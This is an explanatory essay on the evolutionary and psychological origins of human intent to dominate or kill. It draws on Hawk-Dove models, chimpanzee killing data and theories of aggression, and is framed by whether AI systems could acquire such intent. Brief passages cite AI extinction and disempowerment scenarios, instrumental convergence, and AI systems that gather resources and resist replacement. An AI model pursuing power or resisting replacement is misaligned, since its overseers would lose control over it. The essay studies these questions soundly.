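# Where the intent to dominate or destroy comes from in humans, and whether it can arise in artificial systems

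## What it means to intend to dominate or to destroy

To intend to dominate others is to aim to rule them by force, threat or coercion. To intend to destroy them is to aim to bring about their death or their end as a group. Both aims are common in human history, and biologists, psychologists and philosophers have long argued about where they come from. As capable artificial intelligence (AI) spreads, people now also ask whether and how an artificial system could develop them.

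Much of the disagreement is about how far the human case applies to machines. A common argument is that clever, well-armed people have subdued weaker ones, so machines cleverer than people might do the same to them. Critics reply that humans crave rank because their ancestors competed for food and mates, and a computer program has no such past. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) drops the comparison and calls "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because a system could do catastrophic harm without consciousness, hostility or any explicit intention to harm. The paper is right that harm does not require malice, since a collapsing bridge can do harm without it. But that leaves open whether a machine could also intend to dominate or destroy. The answer matters in practice because an agent that aims at an outcome, unlike a faulty bridge, will look for another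 way when somebody blocks the first.

### Intending an outcome and foreseeing it

To intend an outcome is to act in order to bring it about. People also cause outcomes that they foresee but don't intend, and outcomes they never thought of. A well-known moral principle rests on the difference between intending a harm and only foreseeing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains it, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The entry compares two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the strategic bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both may kill the same number of people, but only the terror bomber is using the deaths to achieve his goal.

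Writers on AI often use the example of a builder who clears an anthill. If he hates ants and has come to the plot to kill them, he would be disappointed to find that the colony had moved away overnight, and he might go looking for it. If he bears the ants no grudge and simply needs the site for a house, he digs knowing that the digger will crush the anthill. He foresees the ants' deaths but doesn't intend them, because his plan doesn't depend on them. Had the colony moved away overnight, he would have built the same house on the same day. If he never notices the anthill, he neither intends the deaths nor foresees them.

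If ants in the walls would ruin the house, the builder who needs the site may lay poison before he digs, intending to kill them but without any ill will. Even if he only digs, he intends to clear the patch of ground that the ants are in. Some harms are so close to what a person is trying to do that it is hard to say whether they are part of the means or side effects, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of closeness. Asking whether the plan would fail if the harm did not happen settles many cases, but not all.

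Intent is also distinct from feeling. A terror bomber can grieve for the people he sets out to kill, and a strategic bomber can be privately pleased about deaths that are not part of his plan. So we can learn little about what a person or a machine is trying to do from evidence that it feels no hatred.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention lists three uses of the word: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. An officer may intend to seize power next spring, befriend the palace guard with the intention of getting past them, and then take the palace intentionally. Each use calls for different evidence. Observers might learn of the plan from a diary, while the purpose of the friendship may become clear only later. Whether a machine can have intentions in any of these ways is a separate dispute, with its own philosophical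 and formal tests.

### Ruling, destroying and the goals they serve

A ruler needs living subjects. Someone who wants to tax a town, or to see its people bow, loses if they die. *Dominance in Humans*, a review of research on coercive rank by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, describes how this dependence restrains dominant animals and people. Subordinates groom the dominant, share food, spot predators and help in war, and they can withhold any service that nobody can force them to provide. They can also leave. The more a dominant gains from their presence, and the better their prospects elsewhere, the less inequality he can impose. A victim whom someone simply wants dead has no such bargaining power, because he has nothing to withhold. A ruler who stops needing his subjects' labour loses that reason to keep them alive, though he may have others.

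The literature on AI contains a similar pair of outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses any meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, though people might still live in comfort. Either could occur without being intended. For example, people could hand decisions over to machines one by one until they could not realistically take them back, even if no person or machine had set out to rule.

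Either aim can be a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, which an agent wants as a means to another goal. One way to tell which it is is to ask what would make the agent stop. A kidnapper who wants money will usually let the hostage go once he has it, but a kidnapper who enjoys the hostage's fear will not. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| Aim | How the person wants it | Human example | What would end the pursuit |
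| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To dominate | As an instrumental goal | A gang leader threatens shopkeepers so that they pay him every month | The same income from a safer source |
| To dominate | As a final goal | An official humiliates the people who come to his counter because he enjoys their submission, and gains nothing else by it | Loss of the post, or of the appetite |
| To destroy | As an instrumental goal | A terror bomber kills civilians so that their government will give in | The government's surrender |
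| To destroy | As a final goal | A man who hates a neighbouring people wants them dead, though he expects neither land nor safety from it | Their death, or the end of his hatred |

In practice, these categories mix. A conqueror may massacre one town to make others surrender, using destruction as a means of domination. A means can also become an end over time, as when someone who first sought command to get things done comes to enjoy commanding for its own sake. Much of the argument about machines concerns the instrumental rows because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

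### Dominance, prestige and aggression

Dominance is rank or control over others held by force, threat or coercion, whereas prestige is rank that others grant freely because of skill or knowledge. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White drew this contrast in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), and Cheng, Tracy and colleagues illustrate it with two businessmen in *Two Ways to the Top* (2013). Henry Ford II, who built up the Ford Motor Company between 1945 and 1980, humiliated employees at will and told those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." The investor Warren Buffett gained comparable standing because other executives admired his judgement and travelled to Nebraska to ask his opinion.

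Cheng and colleagues then tested whether both routes work. They had strangers carry out a task in groups and afterwards rate one another. The group and outside observers rated both members who used intimidation and members who showed expertise as more influential, and both also scored higher on a measure of how far they had actually swayed the others. The group liked the prestigious members and did not much like the dominant ones. In a second study, new participants watched clips of these meetings while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and they looked more at people high in either dominance or prestige than at people low in both. Dominance and prestige are strategies more than types of person, since a teacher may frighten some pupils into obedience and have the willing respect of others. A person can want influence without wanting to dominate, because influence can come without any threat.

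Researchers use the word "dominance" to mean different things. Personality psychologists often mean an assertive, self-assured manner or a desire for control. Many biologists mean the rank an animal settles into after a series of contests. A finding that "dominant" people become leaders may therefore be about confident talkers as well as bullies.

Aggression is a narrower idea. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* (Lobbestael and Cima, 2021) defines it as behaviour directed at another with the intention of causing harm that the other wants to avoid. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, a review of treatment trials, notes that the intention to harm distinguishes aggression from accidents and surgery. By the same standard, a builder who digs through an anthill to make room for his house is not attacking the ants, but he would be if he did it because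 he hated them.

Psychologists commonly divide aggression by its motive. Reactive aggression is an angry or fearful attack in response to a threat or provocation. Proactive aggression is a planned attack made to gain something. Lobbestael and Cima tested both kinds on 24 men in a virtual alley. In the proactive scene, the participant had to get past a figure blocking a gap in a fence. The figure would move only if hit, but nobody told the participant this. In the reactive scene, the figure walked up and started hitting the participant, who had been told to respond as he thought fit. A later version, set in a bar and run with 50 men, used a cheating, insulting darts player as the provocation and extra money as the prize. Blows struck in the reactive version mostly correlated with the men's own reports of their aggressiveness. The method was worse at measuring proactive aggression, which is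 the kind closest to a plan for domination.

*Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders*, a study that sought agreement among experts, notes that researchers have disputed any strict division between the two kinds of aggression because one person can show both. A single act can also be both provoked and calculated, as when a man broods on an insult for a month and then plans his revenge. A frightened person who lashes out may want only to make the threat go away, so reactive aggression is not necessarily destruction for its own sake.

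### Why a trait evolved and what moves a person now

Explanations of these behaviours answer two different questions. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* makes the usual distinction between ultimate explanations, which tell why a behaviour exists, and proximate explanations, which tell how it works. It treats the two as complementary and warns that writers on human behaviour have confused them. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, would drop the word "ultimate" as ambiguous, because some biologists use it for historical causes and others for adaptive function. For intent, the contrast that matters is between the ancestral history that produced a disposition and the feelings, beliefs and plans at work in a living person. "Evolutionary" and "psychological" are plainer labels for the two sides of that contrast.

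Anger shows why the evolutionary cause of a drive needs to be separated from the goal of the person who has it. *Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published on Read the Sequences, argues that anger exists because angry ancestors had more children, but that it would be absurd to say a man who has just been punched on the nose is subconsciously trying to have children when he is trying to hit back. His brain physically contains the anger but not the reproductive advantage, which is a fact about generations of ancestors. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to power. Stalin may have believed that he was serving humanity, but something in his brain probably registered gains and losses of power and made exercising it pleasant. This is conjecture about Stalin, but it illustrates how the desire for rank may have spread because it helped ancestors reproduce,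 even if the descendant who craves rank wants it as a final goal.

Machines lack the evolutionary past that is one source of the desire for power in humans, but that alone does not rule out other sources. Explaining how a disposition arose, in an animal or a trained machine, also does not settle what the animal or machine is now trying to do.

### How a language model is made

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are language models. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. The numbers start out random. A training program runs passages from a vast collection of books, web pages and computer code through the network, compares each prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the numbers to make that word more probable. After many rounds, the network can continue almost any kind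 of text, including a tyrant's speech in a novel. Developers then train it on sample conversations so that it answers as a helpful assistant. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a human rater, another model or an automatic check scores them, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers or customers may then run the model as an agent. A surrounding program gives it a task, carries out the commands it writes (to run code, search the web or send a message), returns the results as text, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Engineers choose the texts, scoring and instructions, but they do not write goals directly into the network's numbers. If the model has lasting aims, they come from training, and the training scores do not directly show what those aims are.

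### The main positions

One explanation for the human intent to dominate or destroy is that it evolved because ancestors who coerced or killed rivals under the right conditions left more descendants. Another is that it comes from present causes: motives such as fear and revenge, people's circumstances, and differences in personality. People also dispute whether the intent belongs to human nature at all. *Honor in the Wild* presents this dispute through Thomas Hobbes, who stressed human selfishness and predation, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought humans were inherently gentle. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2017), the primatologist Richard Wrangham considers both partly right, because humans are more prone than many primates to proactive aggression and less prone than chimpanzees to reactive aggression.

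The view of machines closest to common sense is that they lack the intent to dominate or destroy because they did not evolve and so never acquired a drive for rank. Some theorists disagree, arguing that any capable agent with goals has reason to seek power, whatever its origins. Others expect competition between AI systems to favour those that gather resources and resist replacement, even if no designer wanted that. A fourth view is that language models acquire the intent from human writing, which is full of conquerors, murderers and rebellious robots.

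## The view that the intent evolved because it paid

Food, mates and territory are limited, so animals of the same species compete for them. An animal that takes them from a rival may leave more offspring, but it also risks a wound that could kill it or make it lose the next fight. Some people think the human readiness to dominate and kill is an adaptation. They argue that ancestors who attacked when the odds were good and held back when the odds were bad left more descendants than those who always fought or never did. If that tendency was partly heritable, natural selection would have spread it.

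### The Hawk-Dove game

In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith applied game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to fights between animals. In the best-known model from that work, the Hawk-Dove game, two animals compete for a prize. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove makes a show of strength but retreats if the other animal attacks. Suppose the prize adds 2 to an animal's expected number of offspring and an injury subtracts 6.

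When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6, so each averages (2 − 6)/2 = −2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the prize of 2 and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves average 1 each, because they share the prize or each win it half the time.

| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a Hawk | −2 | 2 |
| a Dove | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the share of Hawks in the population. A Hawk meets another Hawk with probability *p* and a Dove with probability 1 − *p*, so its average payoff is −2*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 4*p*. A Dove averages 0 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 − *p*. The two do equally well when 2 − 4*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/3.

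The share of Hawks will return to one third if something disturbs it. If only a fifth of the animals are Hawks, a Hawk averages 1.2 and a Dove 0.8, so Hawks leave more offspring and become more common. If half are Hawks, a Hawk averages 0 and a Dove 0.5, so Hawks become rarer. In general, the stable share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury, provided that the loss is greater than the value of the prize. If the loss were only 1, a Hawk would gain on average even from fighting another Hawk, and Doves would disappear.

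At the stable mix, every animal averages 2/3. An all-Dove population would average 1, but selection cannot keep it there, because a single Hawk among Doves gets 2 while the others get 1. The stable one-third share of Hawks can arise because a third of the animals always fight or because every animal fights in a third of its contests. The payoffs are the same either way, but the disposition to fight is common to the whole species only if every animal sometimes fights.

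Real animals can usually assess their opponents to some extent. Suppose the larger animal always wins a fight, and some animals follow the rule "attack if you are larger, give way if you are smaller". Two animals with this rule never injure each other, and each averages 1. A Hawk among them gains 2 against smaller opponents and loses 6 against larger ones, for an average of −2. A Dove among them averages 1/2, because it shares with smaller opponents and gives way to larger ones. Neither can spread, so selection will keep the conditional rule once it is common.

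If size or numbers improve the odds of winning but don't guarantee it, an animal should attack an opponent that will fight back only when its chance of winning is above a certain level. If winning the food is worth 2 and losing the fight is worth −6, an animal with a chance *q* of winning can expect 2*q* − 6(1 − *q*), which is better than walking away only if *q* is above three quarters. For a starving animal to which the same food is worth 5, the threshold drops to about 55%. A gang that catches a lone victim has a chance of winning far above either threshold, though its members may have to share what they gain.

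The game shows which behaviour could spread, but it does not show what an animal wants. Fieldwork is needed to find out whether attacks in nature follow such a rule.

### Killing by chimpanzees

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, and chimpanzees sometimes kill one another. In *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities over five decades. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, in 15 of the 18 communities. Field workers saw 58 of them and inferred another 41 from strong evidence, such as a body with many bite wounds. The other 53 were only suspected, and the main analyses excluded them.

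If killing evolved as a way to remove competitors at little risk, killers should mostly be males, their victims should mostly be unrelated males, and they should attack when they have overwhelming numbers. Records of chimpanzee killings largely match these predictions. Males made up 92% of the attackers and 73% of the victims. Of the 99 chimpanzees whose killings researchers had observed or inferred, 62 belonged to a different community from their killers, although chimpanzees see members of their own community every day and rarely meet outsiders. In the 30 clashes between communities where observers knew the numbers on both sides, attackers outnumbered defenders by a median of eight to one.

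Many of the victims were unweaned infants. An infant cannot fight back, and its death makes its mother fertile again sooner, which can benefit a male. Attackers sometimes pulled an infant away from its mother and left her alive, even though they seemed able to kill her too. This looks more like attackers choosing a victim than a fight escalating.

Some anthropologists, prominently R. Brian Ferguson in *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023), attribute killing among chimpanzees to human impact: clearing forest, hunting, bringing in disease or handing out food. Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing communities. They measured human impact by the size of the protected area, whether people had regularly fed the chimpanzees, and site directors' ratings of disturbance. They also considered the number of adult males, the population density, and whether the chimpanzees belonged to the eastern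 or western branch of the species. A statistical model with only the number of males and the density had 6.8 times as much support as the model with the three human measures. The rate of killing was highest at Ngogo in Uganda, where nobody had fed the chimpanzees and disturbance was fairly low. There were no killings at Bossou, the site that people had altered most.

The evidence for the effects of density and male numbers is weaker than that ratio makes it look. The number of males no longer had a clear effect when Ngogo was excluded, and density no longer had one when either the suspected killings or the bonobos were included. But none of these changes produced a clear effect of human disturbance, so the test is stronger evidence against the critics' explanation than it is for exactly which conditions lead to killing.

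It also left open whether the killers gained anything. Wood, Watts and colleagues looked for a gain at Ngogo in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025). Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them to the north-east. In 2009 they took over land there, enlarging their territory by 22%. Females gave birth to 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. An infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. The proportion of trees in fruit was no higher afterwards, so good seasons are unlikely to be the reason.

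This is the most direct evidence that killing can bring a reproductive benefit, but it comes from one expansion by one community, and there was no similar community that didn't expand to compare it with. The benefit also went to the whole group. Males of the group had fathered all the infants, so the attackers shared in the benefit, but a male who hung back while others fought would have shared in it too. To show that selection favoured the killers themselves, researchers would need to know whether the killers fathered more offspring than the males who took fewer risks.

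The Ngogo community has since provided another test. It broke into two groups, Western and Central, and the split became permanent by 2018. Western males then killed former companions. SciTechDaily's *Largest Known Wild Chimpanzee Community Breaks Apart After Decades of Unity* (2026) lists seven attacks on adult males and 17 on infants up to 2024. The only earlier case of such a split, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, was open to the objection that researchers were feeding the animals, which does not apply at Ngogo. The aggressors were the smaller group, with 10 mature males against about 30, according to Down To Earth's *When bonds break*. This can still fit the idea that chimpanzees attack when they have the numbers, because the odds in each attack matter more here than the size of the two groups. Chimpanzees spend their days in small, changing parties, so ten males moving together can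 outnumber a victim who is on his own.

### Killing across mammals and primates

If killing is partly an evolutionary inheritance, related species should kill their own kind at similar rates. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species. Related species did tend to have similar shares. The average was 0.30%. Almost 40% of the species had at least some such deaths, and the share was higher in social, territorial species than in solitary, non-territorial ones.

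The team then estimated the level for humans from the levels in other mammals, giving most weight to our closest relatives. The estimate was 2% of all deaths, more than six times the average for mammals. This was close to their estimate for the common ancestor of the primates and to the share they found for prehistoric bands and tribes. In later human societies, the level rose and fell with changes in political organisation.

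The 2% supports only limited conclusions. It is an estimate of how people died, which doesn't show how many people were violent, because a few very violent people can cause many deaths. A level of violence shared by related species also need not be useful to each of them. And a species' place in the evolutionary tree is only a loose guide to how violent it is, since chimpanzees and bonobos are closely related but differ sharply.

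The figure also combines very different acts. It covers infanticide, cannibalism and clashes between groups in other mammals, and war, murder, infanticide and execution in humans. A male who kills an infant to mate with its mother has a different aim from an army that destroys a city, and selection might have favoured one without favouring the other.

Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, make this criticism and try to avoid the problem by treating different violent acts separately. They gathered data on 100 kinds of wild, group-living primate, including humans. For each kind, they recorded how common mild aggression was within and between groups, counting threats, chases, shoves and bites that did not endanger life. They also recorded whether adults ever killed infants, adults of their own group, or adults of other groups. Infanticide occurred in 65% of the kinds studied,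 the killing of adults from other groups in 22%, and the killing of adults within the group in 19%.

They then tested which of these behaviours had evolved together, after accounting for the similarity between related species. The kinds of killing were correlated to some extent, more strongly in males than in females. The correlation between the two kinds of adult killing was about 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Mild aggression had no clear relation to any kind of killing.

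This matters for whether dominance and destruction come from one drive. Many primates win and keep rank through threats, chases and shoves within their group. Majolo and colleagues did not find that species with more of this aggression also tend to be the ones that kill, which suggests that killing is not just a more intense form of it. A strong desire for rank is therefore weak evidence of a desire to kill. The result makes sense if killing serves to remove competitors, since a dominant animal needs its subordinates alive.

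The data do not rule out a connection, because the uncertainty around the correlations with mild aggression is wide enough to allow a moderate link in either direction. The team could record only whether killing ever occurred, so a species with a single known case counts the same as one that kills often. Mild aggression is also a rough measure of dominance, since a dominant individual that nobody challenges has little need to threaten others. The study compares species, so it does not show whether the people who most want to rule are also the most willing to kill.

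### Low tempers and planned killing

Wrangham draws on comparisons with other apes to argue that humans combine low reactive aggression with high proactive aggression. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) estimates that aggressive conflict within human groups is a hundredth to a thousandth as frequent as among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. But he finds that deaths from fighting between groups are within the same order of magnitude for mobile hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees.

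Wrangham explains the calm by comparing humans with domestic animals. From the late 1950s the Soviet biologist Dmitri Belyaev bred silver foxes solely for low aggression towards their keepers. Domestic mammals commonly have traits such as floppy ears, shorter muzzles and smaller teeth, and Del Savio and Mameli recount in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (2020) that the foxes developed many such traits within a few generations. Early *Homo sapiens* fossils from Morocco, about 315,000 years old, also have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their ancestors. Wrangham infers that selection was already acting against hot-tempered humans.

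In most primates that live in groups with several males and several females, the male who wins the fights fathers the most young, so the puzzle is what could have stopped violent men from doing the same. Wrangham considers nine explanations and finds that most don't account for this. Women may have preferred gentler men, and hunters may have preferred cooperative partners, but a strong enough bully could have forced himself on the women and taken the hunters' food. Weapons would have helped weaker men resist him, but people had good spears at least 400,000 years ago, and other human species had weapons without showing the same signs of domestication.

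Wrangham's own answer is that language let weaker men agree on a victim, find out who else was willing to kill him, and arrange to do it when he could not fight back. In terms of the Hawk-Dove game, they could be almost certain of winning, with very little risk of injury. Wrangham builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea that hunter-gatherers kept would-be despots down, by execution if necessary. If such executions were common enough, men who flew into a rage whenever somebody challenged them would have left fewer children, but men who could wait and plan a killing would not have. Selection could therefore have reduced reactive aggression while leaving proactive aggression high.

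On this account, the intent to destroy served as a defence against domination, with conspirators killing a man so that he could not rule them. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, follows Boehm in pointing out that a coalition able to kill the strongest man safely can kill anyone else too. People would then have had good reason to avoid a reputation for selfishness or trouble-making, and he thinks this pressure helped to shape conformity and moral feeling over at least 12,000 generations. Chimpanzees also gang up on members of their own community and sometimes kill them, but they cannot tell one another whom they want to kill or agree on a time and place.

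The execution hypothesis is hard to test, as Wrangham concedes. Nobody knows how often people executed one another hundreds of thousands of years ago, or when language became good enough for a conspiracy. Theorists have not yet modeled formally when subordinates would gain by killing a leader, who might also be useful to them. The comparison with domestic animals is also open to doubt, because the mix of traits varies among domestic species, and short faces and small teeth in humans might have separate causes. Del Savio and Mameli describe a rival account by Helen Leach, who attributes such changes to life in permanent settlements. That might explain later changes in human bodies, but not the changes seen in fossils from long before anyone settled down.

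Wrangham also reaches his conclusion partly by elimination, which works only if the right explanation is on his list and the ones he rejects could not have worked together. The contrast between people's slowness to anger and their ability to plan a killing does not depend on his conclusion, because people might have become slower to anger for some other reason.

### Bonobos, and killing as a by-product

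The primatologist Frans de Waal accepted that chimpanzees are violent by nature but objected to drawing conclusions about humans from chimpanzees alone. He pointed out that bonobos, which mingle peacefully with their neighbours, are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are (Weiler, *tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees*, 2014). Wilson and colleagues had only one suspected killing by bonobos in a combined 92 years of observation. Among chimpanzees, only the eastern branch killed at a clearly higher rate.

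Adaptationists answer that bonobos spend more time in company than eastern chimpanzees do, so a gang will seldom find a victim alone. Female bonobos also band together against aggressive males, which lowers the reward for male violence. Both points fit the idea that animals attack when the risk to themselves is low. But the theory can't be tested if researchers judge whether killing benefited the killers only by whether it happened. They need to measure what attackers risk and gain separately from the killing. When they try, the results do not always fit. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that killings at Taï in Ivory Coast stayed rare even when the chimpanzees lived at higher density and in larger communities, conditions that usually go with more killing.

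Bonobos can be aggressive too. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* compares groups of both species in captivity. The three most aggressive groups were two of bonobos and one of chimpanzees, and so were the three calmest. Captive animals have no neighbouring groups to raid, so the comparison covers only quarrels inside a group. Together with the field records, it suggests that bonobos quarrel a good deal but hardly ever kill. Majolo and colleagues found the same separation between quarrelling and killing across primates.

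*A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* notes that nobody can tell whether the similarity between humans and chimpanzees in deaths from fighting between groups came from their last common ancestor or evolved separately in each species.

Killing may not be an adaptation at all. An adaptation is a trait that selection favoured because of something it does, while a by-product accompanies such a trait, as the red colour of blood accompanies the molecule that carries oxygen. Selection might have favoured animals that drove their rivals away, and the fights might occasionally have escalated enough to kill. Majolo and colleagues suspect that most killings of adults by non-human primates, with the possible exception of chimpanzees, are unplanned, for instance when an animal gets cut off from its group during a clash.

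Much of the chimpanzee evidence fits this explanation too. If deaths were a by-product of males defending territory, most attackers would still be males, many victims would be outsiders, and fights would be deadliest for the side with fewer animals. The births at Ngogo show that a large benefit can follow killing today, but a trait can be useful without having evolved for that use. The attackers who took infants and spared the mothers are harder to explain as defending territory, because they seem to have picked their victims.

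In humans, the intent to kill could also be a by-product of the skills used in hunting. People who could hunt large animals together already knew how to plan, cooperate and kill at little risk to themselves. Wrangham takes this skill as evidence that executions would have been safe for the executioners. But it also means that anyone with a reason to want a person dead could act on it without a separate drive to kill. Comparison with other species cannot settle which explanation is right, because no other living animal is known to plan killings as people do. If the intent is a by-product, it could arise in any creature that has a motive and can plan, even if killing never benefited its ancestors.

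## The view that motives, circumstances and personality produce it

If anyone with a motive and the ability to plan can come to intend a killing, the motive still has to be explained. Psychologists have proposed an inborn urge to destroy, anger at being thwarted, imitation, greed, wounded pride, moral conviction and pleasure in cruelty. Most of these proposals are compatible with an evolutionary history, because they concern what moves a living person. They conflict over what would have to change for that person to stop.

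### Drives, frustration and imitation

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, proposed in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920) that living things have a drive to return to the lifeless state they came from. He later argued that people turn part of this death drive outwards, as aggression, and so avoid destroying themselves. The idea is almost impossible to test, because Freud could explain a murder as the drive turned outwards, a suicide as the drive turned inwards, and a quiet life as the drive held in check.

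The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm replied in *The Anatomy of Human Destructiveness* (1973) that Freud had failed to distinguish two kinds of aggression. Humans share defensive aggression with other animals, and it stops when the threat has gone. Fromm thought that cruelty and destructiveness for their own sake were unique to humans and came from character. Someone who cannot affect the world by making things or winning love may try to do so by breaking things. This idea can be tested, since it predicts that thwarted and powerless people will be more destructive. But Fromm relied heavily on the life stories of men such as Hitler and Himmler, which he interpreted already knowing what they had done.

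Experimental psychologists proposed a simpler cause, frustration. In *Frustration and Aggression* (1939), John Dollard, Neal Miller and colleagues at Yale claimed that aggression always follows from frustration, meaning interference with a person's progress towards a goal, and that frustration always leads to some form of aggression. If the person responsible is out of reach or too dangerous to attack, the frustrated person may attack someone else. This displaced aggression is the best-supported part of the theory. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, cite reviews that found it to be a reliable effect, particularly in antisocial people who face repeated small provocations.

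Both uses of "always" were wrong. A hired killer need not be frustrated, and people who meet an obstacle often give up, ask for help or go round it. Miller soon conceded that frustration can lead to other responses. In 1989 the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz argued that frustration causes aggression only to the extent that it is unpleasant, as heat and pain are.

Albert Bandura's social learning theory holds that people learn aggressive behaviour by watching others. In a 1961 experiment, he and his colleagues had nursery-school children watch an adult punch an inflatable doll and hit it with a mallet. When the children were later given the doll, many copied the adult's blows and words, while children who had seen a calm adult rarely did. In a 1965 follow-up, Bandura showed children a film in which the attacker was rewarded, punished or faced no consequences. Children who had seen the punishment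 copied the attacker less. The difference disappeared when Bandura offered all the children treats for showing what they had seen, so those who had copied less had still learned the behaviour.

The weakness of this evidence is that the children attacked a doll, which is designed to be hit and can't be hurt. If aggression means intending a harm that the victim wants to avoid, the children may not have been aggressive. Bandura showed that people can learn from an example how to attack and whether to expect a reward for it, but he did not show that they learn a wish to hurt.

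### Gain, pride and ideals

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister sorted the motives for violence into four "roots" in *Evil* (1997): gain, threatened pride, ideals and sadism. He added that most people restrain most of their violent impulses, so violence often begins when self-control fails. One war can involve all four motives. A general may want the enemy's oil, his president may want revenge for an insult, a volunteer may believe he is saving his faith, and a prison guard may enjoy hurting prisoners.

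Violence for gain is the simplest kind to explain. The attacker wants money, land, sex or office and thinks that force will get it. Woodworth and Porter (2002), in *In Cold Blood*, studied the files of 125 convicted killers in Canada and judged how far each killing had served a purpose such as getting money. They classed 93% of the killings by psychopaths as mainly instrumental, against 48% of those by other offenders. Psychopaths are people with a lasting pattern of callousness and impulsiveness. Their callousness removes some of the reluctance that stops other people with the same motive, though it does not itself give them a motive to kill. The study's main weakness is that raters had to infer motives from official files. The explanation also becomes too broad if any satisfaction counts as a gain, because revenge and cruelty would then be instrumental too.

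Threatened pride works differently, because the attacker may be willing to lose by the attack. In a 1998 experiment by Bushman and Baumeister, students wrote an essay, received either praise or insults about it from a supposed partner, and then played a reaction game in which they could blast an opponent with noise. The loudest blasts came from students who were high in narcissism, an inflated view of oneself combined with a craving for admiration, and had just been insulted by their opponent. Self-esteem alone made little difference. A simple theory of displaced frustration would predict that the insulted narcissists would also take their anger out on an innocent third person, but they did not.

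Noise blasts are a mild, artificial form of harm. *The dark sides of the brain* (Dugré, Hopfer and Winters, 2025), a review of brain-imaging studies, excludes noise-blast studies, partly because their results correlate poorly with scores on aggression questionnaires.

Some violence that looks like a reaction to wounded pride may be closer to a deliberate strategy. *Honor in the Wild* describes herding societies where no police or courts protect property. Animals are easy to steal, so a herdsman benefits from a reputation for violent revenge, and he may have to answer even a trivial insult to keep it. The paper also tests this idea with a survey of more than 25,000 fifteen-year-olds in over 1,300 school classes. A pupil's own commitment to retaliation was less strongly linked with violence in classes where many others shared that commitment. This makes sense if some pupils use violence to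 raise their standing but avoid classmates who will hit back. By the same reasoning, classes that mixed committed retaliators with gentle pupils should have had more violence, because they offered more easy victims, but they did not. The evidence that such violence is calculated is therefore partial, and a survey cannot show whether an individual pupil acted from calculation or only from fury.

Baumeister's third root, ideals, covers people who harm others for what they take to be a good cause. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai made the much broader claim that most violence is meant as morally right. The attacker feels that a relationship requires it, as when a father beats a disobedient son or a gang punishes an informer. Fiske and Rai do not claim that he is correct. *Honor in the Wild* reports that they think the most common moral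 motive for violence is probably to restore a social hierarchy. The study also describes Christopher Boehm's fieldwork in Montenegrin mountain villages, where a man who wanted to keep a decent standing had a moral duty to take revenge. Among Greek Sarakatsan shepherds, a killing that honour required could also bring a man prestige and pleasure, so a single act can satisfy several motives at once.

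Rai, Valdesolo and Graham found some experimental support in *Dehumanization Increases Instrumental Violence, but Not Moral Violence* (2017). Describing strangers in dehumanising language made participants more willing to imagine harming them for money, but not more willing to harm people for behaving immorally. This fits the idea that moral punishment needs a victim who can understand and deserve it, while people who harm for profit find it easier not to think of the victim as a person. But most of the harms were imagined, and the experiments can't show what share of real violence is morally motivated.

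That share is the weak point of the theory. People who have hurt someone have an obvious reason to say the victim deserved it, so a sincere motive can look just like an excuse. The theory also defines violence as moral whenever it regulates a relationship, which includes a great many ordinary quarrels. The narrower claim that some people kill because they think they ought to is well supported, and it is enough to show that a conscience does not always prevent violence.

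### Why people want power

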